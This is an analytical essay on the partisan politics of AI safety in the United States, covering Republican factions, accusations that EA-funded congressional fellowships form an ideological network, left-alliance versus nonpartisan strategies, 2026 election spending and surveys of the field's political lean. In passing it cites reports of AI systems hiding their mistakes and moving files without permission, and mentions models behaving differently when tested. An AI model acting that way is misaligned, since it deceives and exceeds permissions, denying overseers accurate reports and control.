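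The American Conservative places most elected Republicans in a large middle group between the tech right and the populists. This group generally favors business and growth and often knows little about AI. Its members usually side with the tech right but make small concessions. On data centers, for example, they want the companies to pay extra for electricity but don't support the tighter limits that populists propose.

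The magazine counts Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, among the more thoughtful members of this group. On September 30, 2026, he single-handedly blocked a bill by fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn that would have let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

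In 2025 Leicht argued that the tech right would lose influence as the public came to care about AI, because it brought Trump few voters. He didn't welcome this, since he thought populists understood the technology poorly and would make policy worse, even for people worried about the most advanced systems. He discounted Hawley's bill with Richard Blumenthal on federal evaluation because senators risk little by proposing bills that are unlikely to pass. Divisions on the right also gave outsiders some freedom to act, which they would lose if the White House and Republicans in Congress united behind the populists.

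Events since then support his forecast better than his preference for the tech right. Sacks has left his post as AI czar, and Hawley has made opposition to AI more central to his politics. After Trump called the dangers of AI a hoax, more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took those dangers seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Voting for a rule that cost AI companies money while Trump opposed it would be stronger evidence of their concern than comments to a reporter.

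### Limits on use and limits on development

Many populist proposals restrict how people use AI but not how companies develop it. A law that requires human drivers in trucks or keeps children away from chatbots doesn't make a company test its next model for dangerous abilities. Some AI safety advocates therefore see populists as useful on single votes, such as those on preemption, but not as lasting allies. Leicht adds that a populist takeover of AI policy could push dangerous development further into secrecy.

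One reply is that a law closing large markets to AI, such as trucking and medical advice, would reduce what investors expect to earn and so what they are willing to spend on building models. The effect might be large if many countries passed such laws. But a company could still use its best models internally to design better ones, which greatly worries researchers who fear loss of control. Hawley's limits on the jobs AI can do would hardly affect that internal use.

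Other conservative proposals do apply to development. The government could inspect a system before its public release, and the ban proposed at NatCon would stop work on superintelligence. Restrictions on data centers would affect both development and use, because companies need data centers to train models and to run them for customers.

Data centers have also become a main target of Humans First, which held a national day of protest against them in the summer of 2026. But the group appears to prefer local vetoes to a national limit. On what looks like a test version of its website, it opposes a national moratorium on data centers and supports each community's right to protect itself. A company blocked in New Jersey can still build in Texas, so local vetoes would slow AI development only if a great many places used them.

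## The charge that AI safety fellowships serve an ideological network

Some critics think that donors connected to effective altruism use fellowships to put allies inside the government. In their view, recruiting fellows from both parties would only disguise this, because a Republican fellow gives the same donors access to Republican offices. The charge combines four claims: one network of donors pays people who work in government, those people share a doctrine, the doctrine favors certain AI companies, and the network is left-wing. Each could be true without the others, and the critics who first made the charge hardly mentioned party.

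### How the charge moved from left to right

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* brought the charge to a wide audience in October 2023. It reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, and had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group. Horizon fellows worked on AI or biosecurity for all three of then-Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's chief allies on AI legislation, a Democrat and two Republicans. Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked or had worked at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for two committees important to AI rules.

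From this, Politico inferred that the network was pushing Congress to focus on the danger of human extinction instead of harms that AI was already causing. Its evidence that fellows had changed any bill was thin. Open Philanthropy said on its website that fellows would help draft legislation, and photographs showed two of them at a closed Senate forum on AI. But Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow worked on licensing, and the office of Todd Young, one of the two Republicans, said its fellow had little to do with AI policy.

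The critics in the story worried about present harms and corporate influence. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that lawmakers would neglect bias, misinformation and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction". In a Fortune newsletter, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, Lazzaro (2023) presented the fellowships as Silicon Valley's attempt to sway officials from the inside. She also noted that five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, far more than the $3 million for fellows. The conservative Daily Caller News Foundation retold Politico's story.

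In the fall of 2025, the Washington Examiner, a conservative newspaper, reported in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* that Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, along with others in the White House and the departments of Defense and Commerce. Two of Horizon's profiles described fellows who had worked on export controls, which many effective altruists support. One had worked at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the other at the Commerce Department's export control bureau, and both received offers to stay in government.

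The Washington Examiner also pointed to Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a fellow and in August 2025 introduced a bill giving American customers priority over foreign ones for the best AI chips. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had shaped the bill. This is weak evidence of the fellow's influence, because Banks was a China hawk before Horizon existed. He may have taken the fellow because he already wanted export controls.

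In September 2026, after several AI company leaders called for slower development, the Trump administration joined the attack. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that its under secretary for research, Emil Michael, called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian". David Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of organizations linked to effective altruism. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes a wider social media effort that cast effective altruists as the enemy.

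Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells AI software to the Pentagon, made the most elaborate version of the charge in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (2026). He called EA an "unseen force" whose money reaches both the institutions that build AI and those that want to govern it. He compared its members to Lenin's vanguard, a small group that claims a special right to direct everyone else.

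A memo that circulated in the White House the same month focused on Anthropic. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that its author, a Trump political adviser who did not work in the White House, wrote that EA had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as one of the network's builders. Amodei denies being a member of the movement. His sister Daniela, the company's president, has said she does not identify with the term.

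These attacks were mostly about EA's ideas and its ties to Anthropic, and they added little to the earlier reporting on fellows. The Pentagon had even employed people from the Horizon program, which it might have been expected to avoid. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), a notice for applicants, lists the Department of War, the administration's name for the Pentagon, among the full-time employers of former fellows.

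Some conservatives object to the network but not to AI oversight. Rasley, in *Don't Put These Woke Globalists In Charge Of American Artificial Intelligence*, was alarmed by reports of AI systems hiding mistakes and moving files without permission. He opposed having METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, serve as a watchdog because he considered its staff "globalists" and too close to Anthropic. He might accept watchdogs chosen by people he trusts, which is an argument for conservative experts from outside the network.

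The left continued to criticize effective altruism after the right began to do so. In The New Republic, *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) argued that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified their hoarding of wealth. This account presents the movement as a tool of American billionaires, whereas the one from the right presents it as a threat to American business.

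### Who pays and who gives the orders

The claim about money is largely true of Horizon's early years. Good Ventures, another foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner. That was more than four times the $2.66 million Horizon spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Horizon had other donors, including the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation, but its director, Remco Zwetsloot, did not answer when Politico asked what share of the money still came from Open Philanthropy.

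Later filings make the question harder to settle. In Grantable's list of tax filings, the two largest gifts to Horizon for 2024 are $7.5 million through National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million through Vanguard Charitable. Both manage donor-advised funds, which don't have to name the donor behind each gift, so the money may have come from new donors or from the old ones. Horizon accepts no government or corporate funding, according to a 2026 profile by fundsforNGOs, but that policy would not exclude a gift from an AI company's founder.

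Horizon's main defense is that its donors do not control what fellows do. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellows and hosts choose each other and decide on the work together. He said Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who seem to want particular policy outcomes. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, told Politico that his organization had played no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows, even while incubating the program. Senator Martin Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior aides.

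These arrangements make it hard for a donor to dictate a bill. They protect less well against subtler influence, because an aide who knows little about AI cannot easily tell when a fellow has left out a good argument, and offices take fellows because their staff lack that knowledge. A second specialist with a different background would help more than another layer of supervision.

### What the fellows believe

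Politico found one document that supports the claim of a shared doctrine. In August 2022, Open Philanthropy said on a page about the fellowship that it would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in "global catastrophic risks". It also said there that the program valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. The wording about shared interests later disappeared from Horizon's description of the fellowship. Horizon and Open Philanthropy denied screening applicants for their beliefs about long-term risks.

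Some of the fellows' work does not fit the charge. One early fellow helped run the government's free COVID test and mask program, and others examined AI tools for fairness or studied technology infrastructure in Africa. The Washington Examiner reported that some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic arguments and burdensome regulation. A person close to Horizon told the newspaper that fellows held a wide range of views on EA and export controls.

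A few dissenting essays cannot show what most fellows believe, and both newspapers counted offices and money rather than measuring opinions. An anonymous survey asking fellows and other AI policy staff to rank the same risks would be much better evidence.

The clearest advocacy in Politico's report came from Jeff Alstott, a researcher at the think tank RAND. In April 2023 he circulated a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI, which he said he had sent to about 40 congressional staff of both parties. He asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said he did so because the draft was unfinished, and that the more than $15 million it received from Open Philanthropy that year had not affected its recommendations. The Washington Examiner later reported that RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had told staff in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls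 and a coming executive action. The network's ideas do reach policymakers, but the best-documented route is ordinary think tank research and lobbying of the kind many other interests also fund.

### Whether AI companies benefit

Open Philanthropy had close ties to AI companies. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. When Politico published its story, Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants, sat on Anthropic's board. Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Daniela Amodei at the time.

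It is less clear whether the policies favored those companies. Raji argued that only a few firms could cope with a licensing system, so licenses would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Levine answered that rules for the most advanced models would burden those firms and spare startups and independent researchers, whose systems are less dangerous. Both can be right about different competitors. If, to use invented numbers, a license cost $20 million a year and only the most powerful models needed one, a startup with a small model would pay nothing. The fee would be 0.2% of the budget of a company that spends $10 billion a year, but a fifth of the budget of a challenger with $100 million that wants to build an equally powerful model.

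The companies disagreed about licensing. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to adopt it, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it because it "looks like picking winners." A fellow working on licensing could therefore hardly have served both companies.

Moskovitz told Politico that he would put any return on his Anthropic investment back into philanthropy, and Levine said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company. This answers the suspicion of personal greed, but a foundation that expects money from Anthropic's success still has a reason to want Anthropic to succeed. The philosopher Émile Torres made a similar point more harshly in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026), predicting that a public sale of Anthropic's shares would send billions of dollars to EA. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry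 to Stop It*, also thought the movement had grown too close to AI companies, and wanted "humanists" to take the lead instead. Critics like these fear that the network will be too gentle with the industry, while the White House's allies accuse it of wanting to stifle the industry.

### Whether the network is left-wing

Effective altruists lean left, as about 70 percent did in a survey that Forlini cites. But Horizon's placements don't follow that pattern. Nine of the fifteen congressional fellows the Washington Examiner counted went to Republicans, and the conservative Heritage Foundation also recruited from the program. Export controls, the policy that most concerned the newspaper, have keen supporters among Republican hawks. Banks's office and the office of Elizabeth Warren, one of the most left-wing Democrats in the Senate, worked together on letters about Nvidia's business with China.

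A fellow may not share the politics of the office they work in, so these figures provide little evidence of whether Horizon recruits conservatives. They also will not reassure critics who object to the donors, since those critics would see nine Republican offices as nine successful infiltrations. Even a Trump supporter's organization can attract this suspicion. The Washington Examiner's *effective altruism* archive includes a May 2026 report on the "odd origins" of Humans First, Amy Kremer's group, under a headline that begins "From effective altruists to MAGA".

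Partisan balance therefore addresses the complaint that the field is left-wing, but addressing the complaint that its fellowships serve an ideological network would require funding and recruitment independent of that network. A conservative institute that chose its own fellows and published its donors' names would be much harder to dismiss as a front than a Republican cohort at Horizon.

### Conflicts of interest and congressional rules

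Tim Stretton of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight made the main ethical argument in Politico's story. He thought congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests, or draft laws that might benefit its backers. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman and former chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for full disclosure. He compared Horizon to an imaginary foundation that let the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC pay for foreign policy experts in congressional offices.

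Private pay for fellows is legal, and both newspapers cite the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 as the basis. Senate rules also require outsiders who work full time in a Senate office for more than 90 days a year to agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. This agreement binds the fellow, but it does not stop a donor who cares about AI policy from paying an AI specialist.

Horizon and Open Philanthropy replied that other groups do the same. One of them, TechCongress, had placed 130 fellows on Capitol Hill by the end of 2025, of whom 30 had become full-time congressional staff, according to its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). The comparison shows that the practice is normal, but that doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Applied strictly, Stretton's rule would send AI specialists to work on something else and leave the office to learn about AI from lobbyists, because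 the donors most willing to pay for these specialists usually have views on AI. Disclosure would be much less disruptive. Horizon already publishes its fellows' names and placements, so the main addition would be the names of the people behind the donor-advised funds.

Congress could investigate the charge. Republicans widened their investigations of nonprofits in early 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Congressional Investigations Quarterly* (2026). But neither Politico nor the Washington Examiner reported an official inquiry into Horizon or a change in the rules on private pay. A notice from Rutgers University shows that Horizon was still recruiting in the summer of 2026 for jobs in Congress and the executive branch starting in 2027.

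Some people on both sides of the dispute would prefer that Congress employ its own experts. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026), published in the left-leaning American Prospect, called for rebuilding the in-house technology staff that Congress abolished in 1995, under Newt Gingrich. Zwetsloot has also said he hopes fellowships like Horizon's will one day be unnecessary. In October 2026, no House member seemed to employ anyone who worked only on AI, according to *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026). Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was hiring such a person for the Congress that begins in January 2027.

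## The case for allying with the left, and the case for expertise without party

Some people who share the aims of AI safety think the search for partisan balance is a mistake. Some of them want the movement to ally openly with the left, because they expect the votes for regulation to come from there. Others think experts are most useful when they have no party, because policymakers in both parties can then trust them.

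### Why some advocates would join the left

AI safety advocates want the government to inspect, restrict and perhaps stop some of the richest companies in the world. People on the left often want to regulate large companies, which people on the right seldom do. Some members of the AI safety community add that the industry's keenest promoters have already sided with Republicans, so opposition to AI will grow on the left whether or not the safety movement allies with it. If the safety movement doesn't, they expect some other left-wing movement to take over the issue.

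A stronger version of the argument is that no cause can ever win both parties, and that anyone who wants the government to do something should choose the party that most civil servants prefer. Policy on China is a counterexample, since both parties have supported limits on chip exports even though these limits cost American companies sales.

The left could also bring in people whom AI already harms or threatens. In *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*, an essay for Fox News, the socialist senator Bernie Sanders warns that AI "oligarchs" want to replace workers in general. A movement for everyone who fears losing a job can become much larger than one for people who fear extinction. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that protests against a future superintelligence can rally only so many people, especially with hedged demands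 such as a pause that each company would join only if all the others did. The two concerns can go together. In April 2026 Sanders convened American and Chinese researchers to call for international cooperation on AI safety, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*.

Some leftists in the community think that an AI catastrophe would probably begin with a few people using AI to make themselves dictators. They want the movement to worry more about power, and they think its lack of left-wing instincts is why many safety researchers joined AI companies and ended up helping them race. Others reply that most employees of these companies are apolitical engineers who like interesting problems. Worrying about power also changes which policies look attractive. A treaty that leaves the most advanced AI to a few supervised companies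 will alarm people who fear dictators, though it may reassure those who fear losing control of AI.

Courting Republicans also has drawbacks. In March 2025 a researcher who worked with the government's AI Safety Institute suggested that many colleagues had cozied up to Republicans to keep a seat at the table, according to a summary of a report in WIRED, *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*. *Are US EAs prepared for democratic backsliding* describes a related temptation to drop work on global health and vaccines because Republicans might call it "woke" and stop listening on AI. It is also unclear how much goodwill such caution earns. Leicht calls AI safety advocates perhaps the most pro-technology and least left-aligned of the tech right's opponents, yet David Sacks repeatedly denounced them.

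### Making AI money toxic

Two groups tried a version of this strategy in the 2026 elections. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates), launched in June with $5 million from tech workers, unions and parents, according to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026). Blavity reported that its co-founder Shaunna Thomas spoke of stopping an "autocratic takeover of the Trump administration and the tech sector", a goal that makes it hard for Republicans to join. The other group, Tomorrow Together, belongs to Democratic operatives and bought $2.5 million in advertisements against two Republican senators, Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas, according to *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026).

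Both groups aim to make industry money less useful to candidates. A donation normally helps because it pays for advertising. But if accepting it also brings many hostile advertisements about the donor, in a year when voters dislike the industry, the money may lose more votes than it wins, and candidates will start to refuse it. The threat only deters Democrats if the groups also oppose Democrats who take the money. Guardrails Alliance therefore also opposed Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat backed by the industry's super PAC, Leading the Future (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). Donors felt pressure too, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew $25 million from Leading the Future after tech workers objected.

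The two groups opposed ten candidates, and all ten lost. But nine were Republicans running in a Democratic wave, and Gage warns that it is hard to separate the effect of the money from that of the wave. The exception was Gomez, who lost to a democratic socialist.

The strategy is awkward for the safety movement because much of its own political money comes from an AI company. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, by Gage's count, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First another $1 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Voters who have come to distrust AI money may also distrust Anthropic's, even though the company wants more rules.

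Tomorrow Together's founders want Democrats to be the party voters trust on AI. According to ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026), one founder, Rob Flaherty, said at a conference after the election that voters hadn't known which party to trust on AI when the campaign began, and that Trump had since given Democrats the lead. The hope is that a party that campaigns on a promise will have to deliver something. But at the same conference, the data analyst David Shor called AI a rare issue on which voters of both parties favor regulation, which is at least as good a reason to work with both.

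Democrats may also deliver something other than safety rules. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) reports that they ran advertisements against technology companies or data centers in more than 130 races. *Democrats Are Playing With the AI Fire* (Gallagher, 2026) notes that the AI and cryptocurrency industries put more than $520 million into the campaign and looked for allies in both parties.

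### Whether the left takes AI seriously

Many people on the left think AI is mostly hype. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* cites left-wing magazines that describe language models as machines that guess the next word and can't understand anything. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna called their 2025 book *The AI Con*. This view badly underestimates current systems, and Transformer compares it to the arguments conservatives once used to dismiss climate change. It also leads to different policies, because if AI is a bubble, the government can wait for it to burst.

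The left's politicians take AI more seriously than its intellectuals do. Sanders calls it the most transformational technology in history, and Alex Bores told Transformer that the voters he met worried about what AI could do and didn't dismiss it. Bracy, a progressive, agrees in *The Critics are Right* that the left could lose the issue and wants it to settle on a consistent message. *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate* rejects Transformer's criticism of the left.

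On a single vote, such as one on inspections, someone who doubts that AI is powerful may be as good an ally as someone who believes it, but the difference matters when staff draft legislation. Staff who think AI is a scam will probably write rules about false advertising and electricity bills, and may never ask whether a model behaves differently when it is being tested. Even the populists who accept that AI is powerful mostly think the problem is who controls it, according to Gage, whereas many safety researchers would worry about the technology no matter who was in charge.

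### Repeal, exclusion and the reply

The main risk of joining the left comes when Republicans govern, as Trump's repeal of Biden's AI order showed. An expert widely seen as part of the Democratic coalition could get a job with a House committee next month, but would have little chance at the agencies that test AI models until January 2029. A change of party can also change the terms agencies use. In 2025, NIST removed "AI safety," "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of the AI Safety Institute's outside partners and asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias," according to a WIRED report republished in EMEA Tribune as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'*.

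Supporters of a left alliance can reply that courting Republicans hasn't produced much. By the time Bannon and other Trump allies sent their letter in May 2026, even the officials who favored tests had backed away from government approval of models, according to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026). If Bannon can't get binding rules from Trump, a researcher who has only recently started appealing to American greatness is unlikely to do better. The administration settled for a "morally binding" but voluntary accord with AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). The accord remains voluntary even though, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), the two sides agreed on December 3 to deadlines for four of its goals, including hiring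 outside safety auditors by the end of the month.

Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the administration's change of heart in the spring to a new model's abilities. On that account, events moved Republicans more than friendly advisers did. But a frightened president will ask people he already trusts what to do next, and those people wouldn't include advocates who had joined the Democrats.

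A more hopeful reply is that one party's ownership of a popular issue can make the other party compete for it. Two days after the midterms, Trump's former press secretary Sean Spicer urged Republicans to write the accord into law so that they could win the issue by 2028, in an opinion piece titled *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* (2026). Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, who may run for president, has also distanced himself from Trump's position. This is thin evidence, and turning the accord into law might only lock in a weak standard. Still, if Republicans did start to compete, the alliance with the left would have gained their support by defeating them in an election.

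Some leftists in the safety community would prefer something looser than an alliance, in which leftists and conservatives each argue for AI safety openly and in their own way, without coordinating or pretending to agree on anything else. Applied to hiring, this is close to Leicht's proposal for separate organizations that different camps can trust.

### Experts without a party

TechCongress, which has placed technologists in congressional offices since 2016, is the clearest example of the opposite approach. According to its *About Us* page, it holds no policy beliefs, advocates nothing, avoids candidates with narrow policy agendas, and accepts no corporate money. It serves Democratic and Republican offices equally, and its fellows have worked for members as far apart as Ted Cruz and Elizabeth Warren.

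No funder may provide more than a quarter of TechCongress's budget, a rule that is hard to meet in a field with few large donors. Under the same rule, Horizon would have needed a total budget of at least $47 million to spend Good Ventures' 2023 gift in one year.

In the case for expertise without party, experts supply the facts and elected members decide the aims. A senator who wants to license advanced AI and a senator who opposes licensing both need to know which models a bill would cover. An adviser who gives them the same answer is useful to both, and can stay useful when the majority changes.

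The invented 60/40 pipeline, which filled 32 jobs under one party and 23 under the other, gives a benchmark for how widely both parties would have to accept experts without a party. A pipeline of 100 such experts would beat its average if each party hired at least 28 of them, and its worst case if each hired at least 24. If each party treated them like members of the other party and hired only 5, they would fill fewer jobs than even the 95/5 pipeline does in its bad years.

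### Trust in offices that hire by loyalty

Cruz and Warren both took fellows from TechCongress, which is good evidence that partisan offices accept nonpartisan help. But a fellow costs the office little and leaves after a year. A senior aide knows which compromises the member would accept and which promises she regrets, so the member will want someone who hopes she wins. So success in fellowships doesn't show that people without a party can get the most influential permanent jobs.

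*Politics is an EA blindspot* points out that campaign work is a common route to a job in an administration, and that strict nonpartisans give up this route. It also argues that silence about politics has left many effective altruists with a poor understanding of the government they want to influence, so deep cuts to foreign aid in 2025 surprised most of them. It still advises most members of the movement to remain nonpartisan, but for advocacy it favors using committed partisans on both sides, as many corporate lobbies do.

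Neutrality may not protect people who already have government jobs either. Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported that when the Trump administration planned cuts in February 2025, Jim Secreto, a former senior aide to Biden's commerce secretary, urged it to keep its "top-notch technical and nonpartisan staff". A recommendation from a former Biden official was unlikely to convince Trump's team that the staff were neutral. An administration can also change what counts as neutral. *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported that NIST had long guarded its reputation as apolitical when the order to remove "ideological bias" reached its scientists. Someone who had spent years measuring whether AI systems treat people fairly could now look partisan without having changed her work.

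### Neutrality and strong views on risk

An adviser who belongs to no party may still have strong opinions on policy. Suppose she thinks advanced AI has a one in five chance of causing a catastrophe, and her office wants a bill that cancels every state law on the subject. A strict nonpartisan would help write the best possible version of that bill. Many people who entered AI policy to prevent a catastrophe would refuse, or would help halfheartedly. Halfhearted help is worse for the office than a refusal because the office can't tell it from full effort.

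A new label won't solve this problem, because officials notice sudden conversions. In Leicht's example, they would see that Paul, the "head of AI security", looks remarkably like Saul, the "head of AI safety" from a few years earlier. A discussion on Leicht's site also describes the scientists who campaigned for a ban on nuclear tests. Other, equally qualified scientists questioned whether a ban was feasible or worthwhile, and the dispute damaged both the proposal and the public's belief that scientists were objective.

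People with strong views can still give fair advice. A doctor can think an operation is foolish and still describe its risks accurately, particularly if she tells the patient what she thinks and where other doctors disagree. AI safety experts can advise both parties in the same way. But while a fellowship that exists to reduce catastrophic risk can be neutral between the parties, it probably can't be neutral about the risk, because adopting TechCongress's rule against agendas would turn away many of the applicants it most wants.

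### Questions of fact behind the five views

The five views rest partly on values, such as how much power companies should have. They also depend on five questions that evidence can help answer:

1. How far does the field lean to one side? If the lean is small, recruiting conservatives is less urgent and the charge of a left-wing network is weak.
2. Does political uniformity harm expert judgment? Supporters of balance think a mixed group makes fewer mistakes. The nonpartisan approach assumes that training and professional habits can do the same job.
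3. Does party decide who gets hired? If it does, people without a party will miss the most important jobs, and each party needs its own experts. If technical skill is usually enough, the search for balance is mostly wasted effort.
4. Can the field recruit conservatives who know the subject and whom other conservatives trust? A left alliance becomes more attractive if they are very scarce. Conservatives who want to lead the work themselves would say that the existing organizations are the wrong recruiters.
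5. Do alliances across party lines last? If they usually collapse once an issue becomes important to voters, advocates who join one party early give up little. If they often survive, joining one party would throw away something valuable.

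## How far the field leans to one side

Surveys leave little doubt that the communities AI safety draws its people from lean heavily to the left. But these surveys cover effective altruists and technical researchers, and nobody seems to have published a comparable survey of people who work on AI policy in Washington. The only evidence on that group is fellowship placements and some donation records, both of which are easy to misread.

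### Surveys of effective altruists and alignment researchers

The largest source is the EA Survey, a recurring questionnaire for people in the effective altruism movement, which had 2,078 respondents in 2024. About 70 percent placed themselves on the left or center-left, 11.9 percent in the center, and 4.5 percent on the right or center-right. Another 7.3 percent called themselves libertarian.

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes two smaller surveys from the same year, one of about 250 effective altruists and one of about 125 alignment researchers. Roughly 80 percent of the effective altruists and 55 percent of the researchers called themselves progressive to some extent. Two effective altruists and four researchers called themselves conservative. Counts this small give imprecise estimates. Even in a random sample, four out of 125 would be consistent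 with a true share anywhere from about 1 to 8 percent.

By contrast, Americans as a whole lean slightly to the right. YouGov's *Political Viewpoint*, a poll of 3,288 adult citizens in the last weeks of 2024, found 26 percent left of center and 34 percent right of center.

| Group | Left or progressive | Center | Right or conservative | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA Survey, 2024 | 70% | 11.9% | 4.5% | 7.3% libertarian |
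| AE Studio, effective altruists | about 80% | not reported | under 1% (2 people) | various |
| AE Studio, alignment researchers | about 55% | not reported | about 3% (4 people) | various |
| YouGov, US adult citizens | 26% | 24% | 34% | 15% not sure |

The gap is too large to be explained by differences in question wording, though YouGov offered no libertarian option and AE Studio asked who was progressive. In the EA Survey, the left outnumbers the right by more than 15 to 1, and would still outnumber it by 6 to 1 if every libertarian counted as right-wing.

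The movement has become somewhat more moderate. In 2022 about 77 percent of respondents leaned left and about 3 percent leaned right. The percentage on the right was higher in 2024, but the sample was about 40 percent smaller, so the number of people on the right was roughly the same. One reader of the results suspected that leftists had quit after the movement's scandals. The survey's organizers tested this by matching people who had answered in both years. Of the 228 matched people who had described themselves as left in 2022, 61 had moved to the center-left by 2024 and only one to the center-right. Leftists were not much more likely to drop out of the survey than people on the center-left or in the center, so most of the change seems to come from people who stayed and changed their answers. Some of it may also be noise, because the left's share in 2022 was unusually high compared with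 earlier years.

### Why these surveys describe policy staff badly

Respondents to these surveys chose to take part, so they may not be representative. AE Studio found nearly all of its participants through posts on two online forums and promised to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response, which appeals most to people who already like the charities. The EA Survey's organizers do not know how well their sample represents the movement, because nobody has a list of its members. Conservatives who feel out of place may also be less willing to fill in a long questionnaire about the community. But for the two sides to be equal in number, people on the left would have to be more than 15 times as likely to respond as conservatives. Self-selection therefore makes the size of the lean uncertain, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

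A bigger problem is that most respondents don't work in policy, and many live in other countries. In the EA Survey, government and policy was the main career strategy of 12.8 percent of highly engaged respondents and 7.2 percent of the less engaged. That would be between 150 and 270 people in the whole sample, spread over many countries. AE Studio surveyed technical alignment researchers and, separately, effective altruists outside technical alignment, so neither survey sampled policy staff as a group. Respondents to the EA Survey named Oxford and Cambridge more often than any other universities, and a British respondent on the center-right may hold views on health care or guns that would make him a Democrat in the United States.

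The policy workforce could lean less than these communities, because Republican offices and conservative think tanks employ some of its members. It could also lean more if people who want to work in government care more about politics and sort themselves by party. The surveys can't show which is true.

### Where fellows work

Fellowships publish the offices where their fellows work, so placements can be counted by party. In the totals below, a committee's majority or minority staff counts toward the party that hired it.

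| Program | Democratic hosts | Republican hosts | No party stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechCongress, 2016 to June 2023 | 45 | 30 | 20 |
| TechCongress, 2025 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| TechCongress, 2026 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Horizon, congressional offices, to fall 2025 | 6 | 9 | not reported |

The 2026 figures come from *Where They're Serving*, a list TechCongress also published for 2025. The one 2026 fellow counted under neither party works for the House Appropriations Committee on making its proceedings more efficient.

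The older list from TechCongress is less even. Democratic hosts make up 60 percent of the placements with a known party. Another 14 fellows went to committees without a stated side. Even if all 14 worked for Republicans, Democratic hosts would still lead 45 to 44. The only available count for the Horizon Institute, by the Washington Examiner, leaves out most of the program. Horizon had more than 100 fellows and alumni by the summer of 2026, according to Binghamton University, and many worked for agencies or think tanks that belong to no party.

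These numbers are very weak evidence of the fellows' own politics. TechCongress (2026) aims to split its placements evenly between the parties, whatever its fellows' politics. If a program with 16 Democrats among its 20 fellows sends ten fellows to each party, at least six Democrats will work for Republicans. Its published list of placements will look the same as that of a program with ten fellows from each party.

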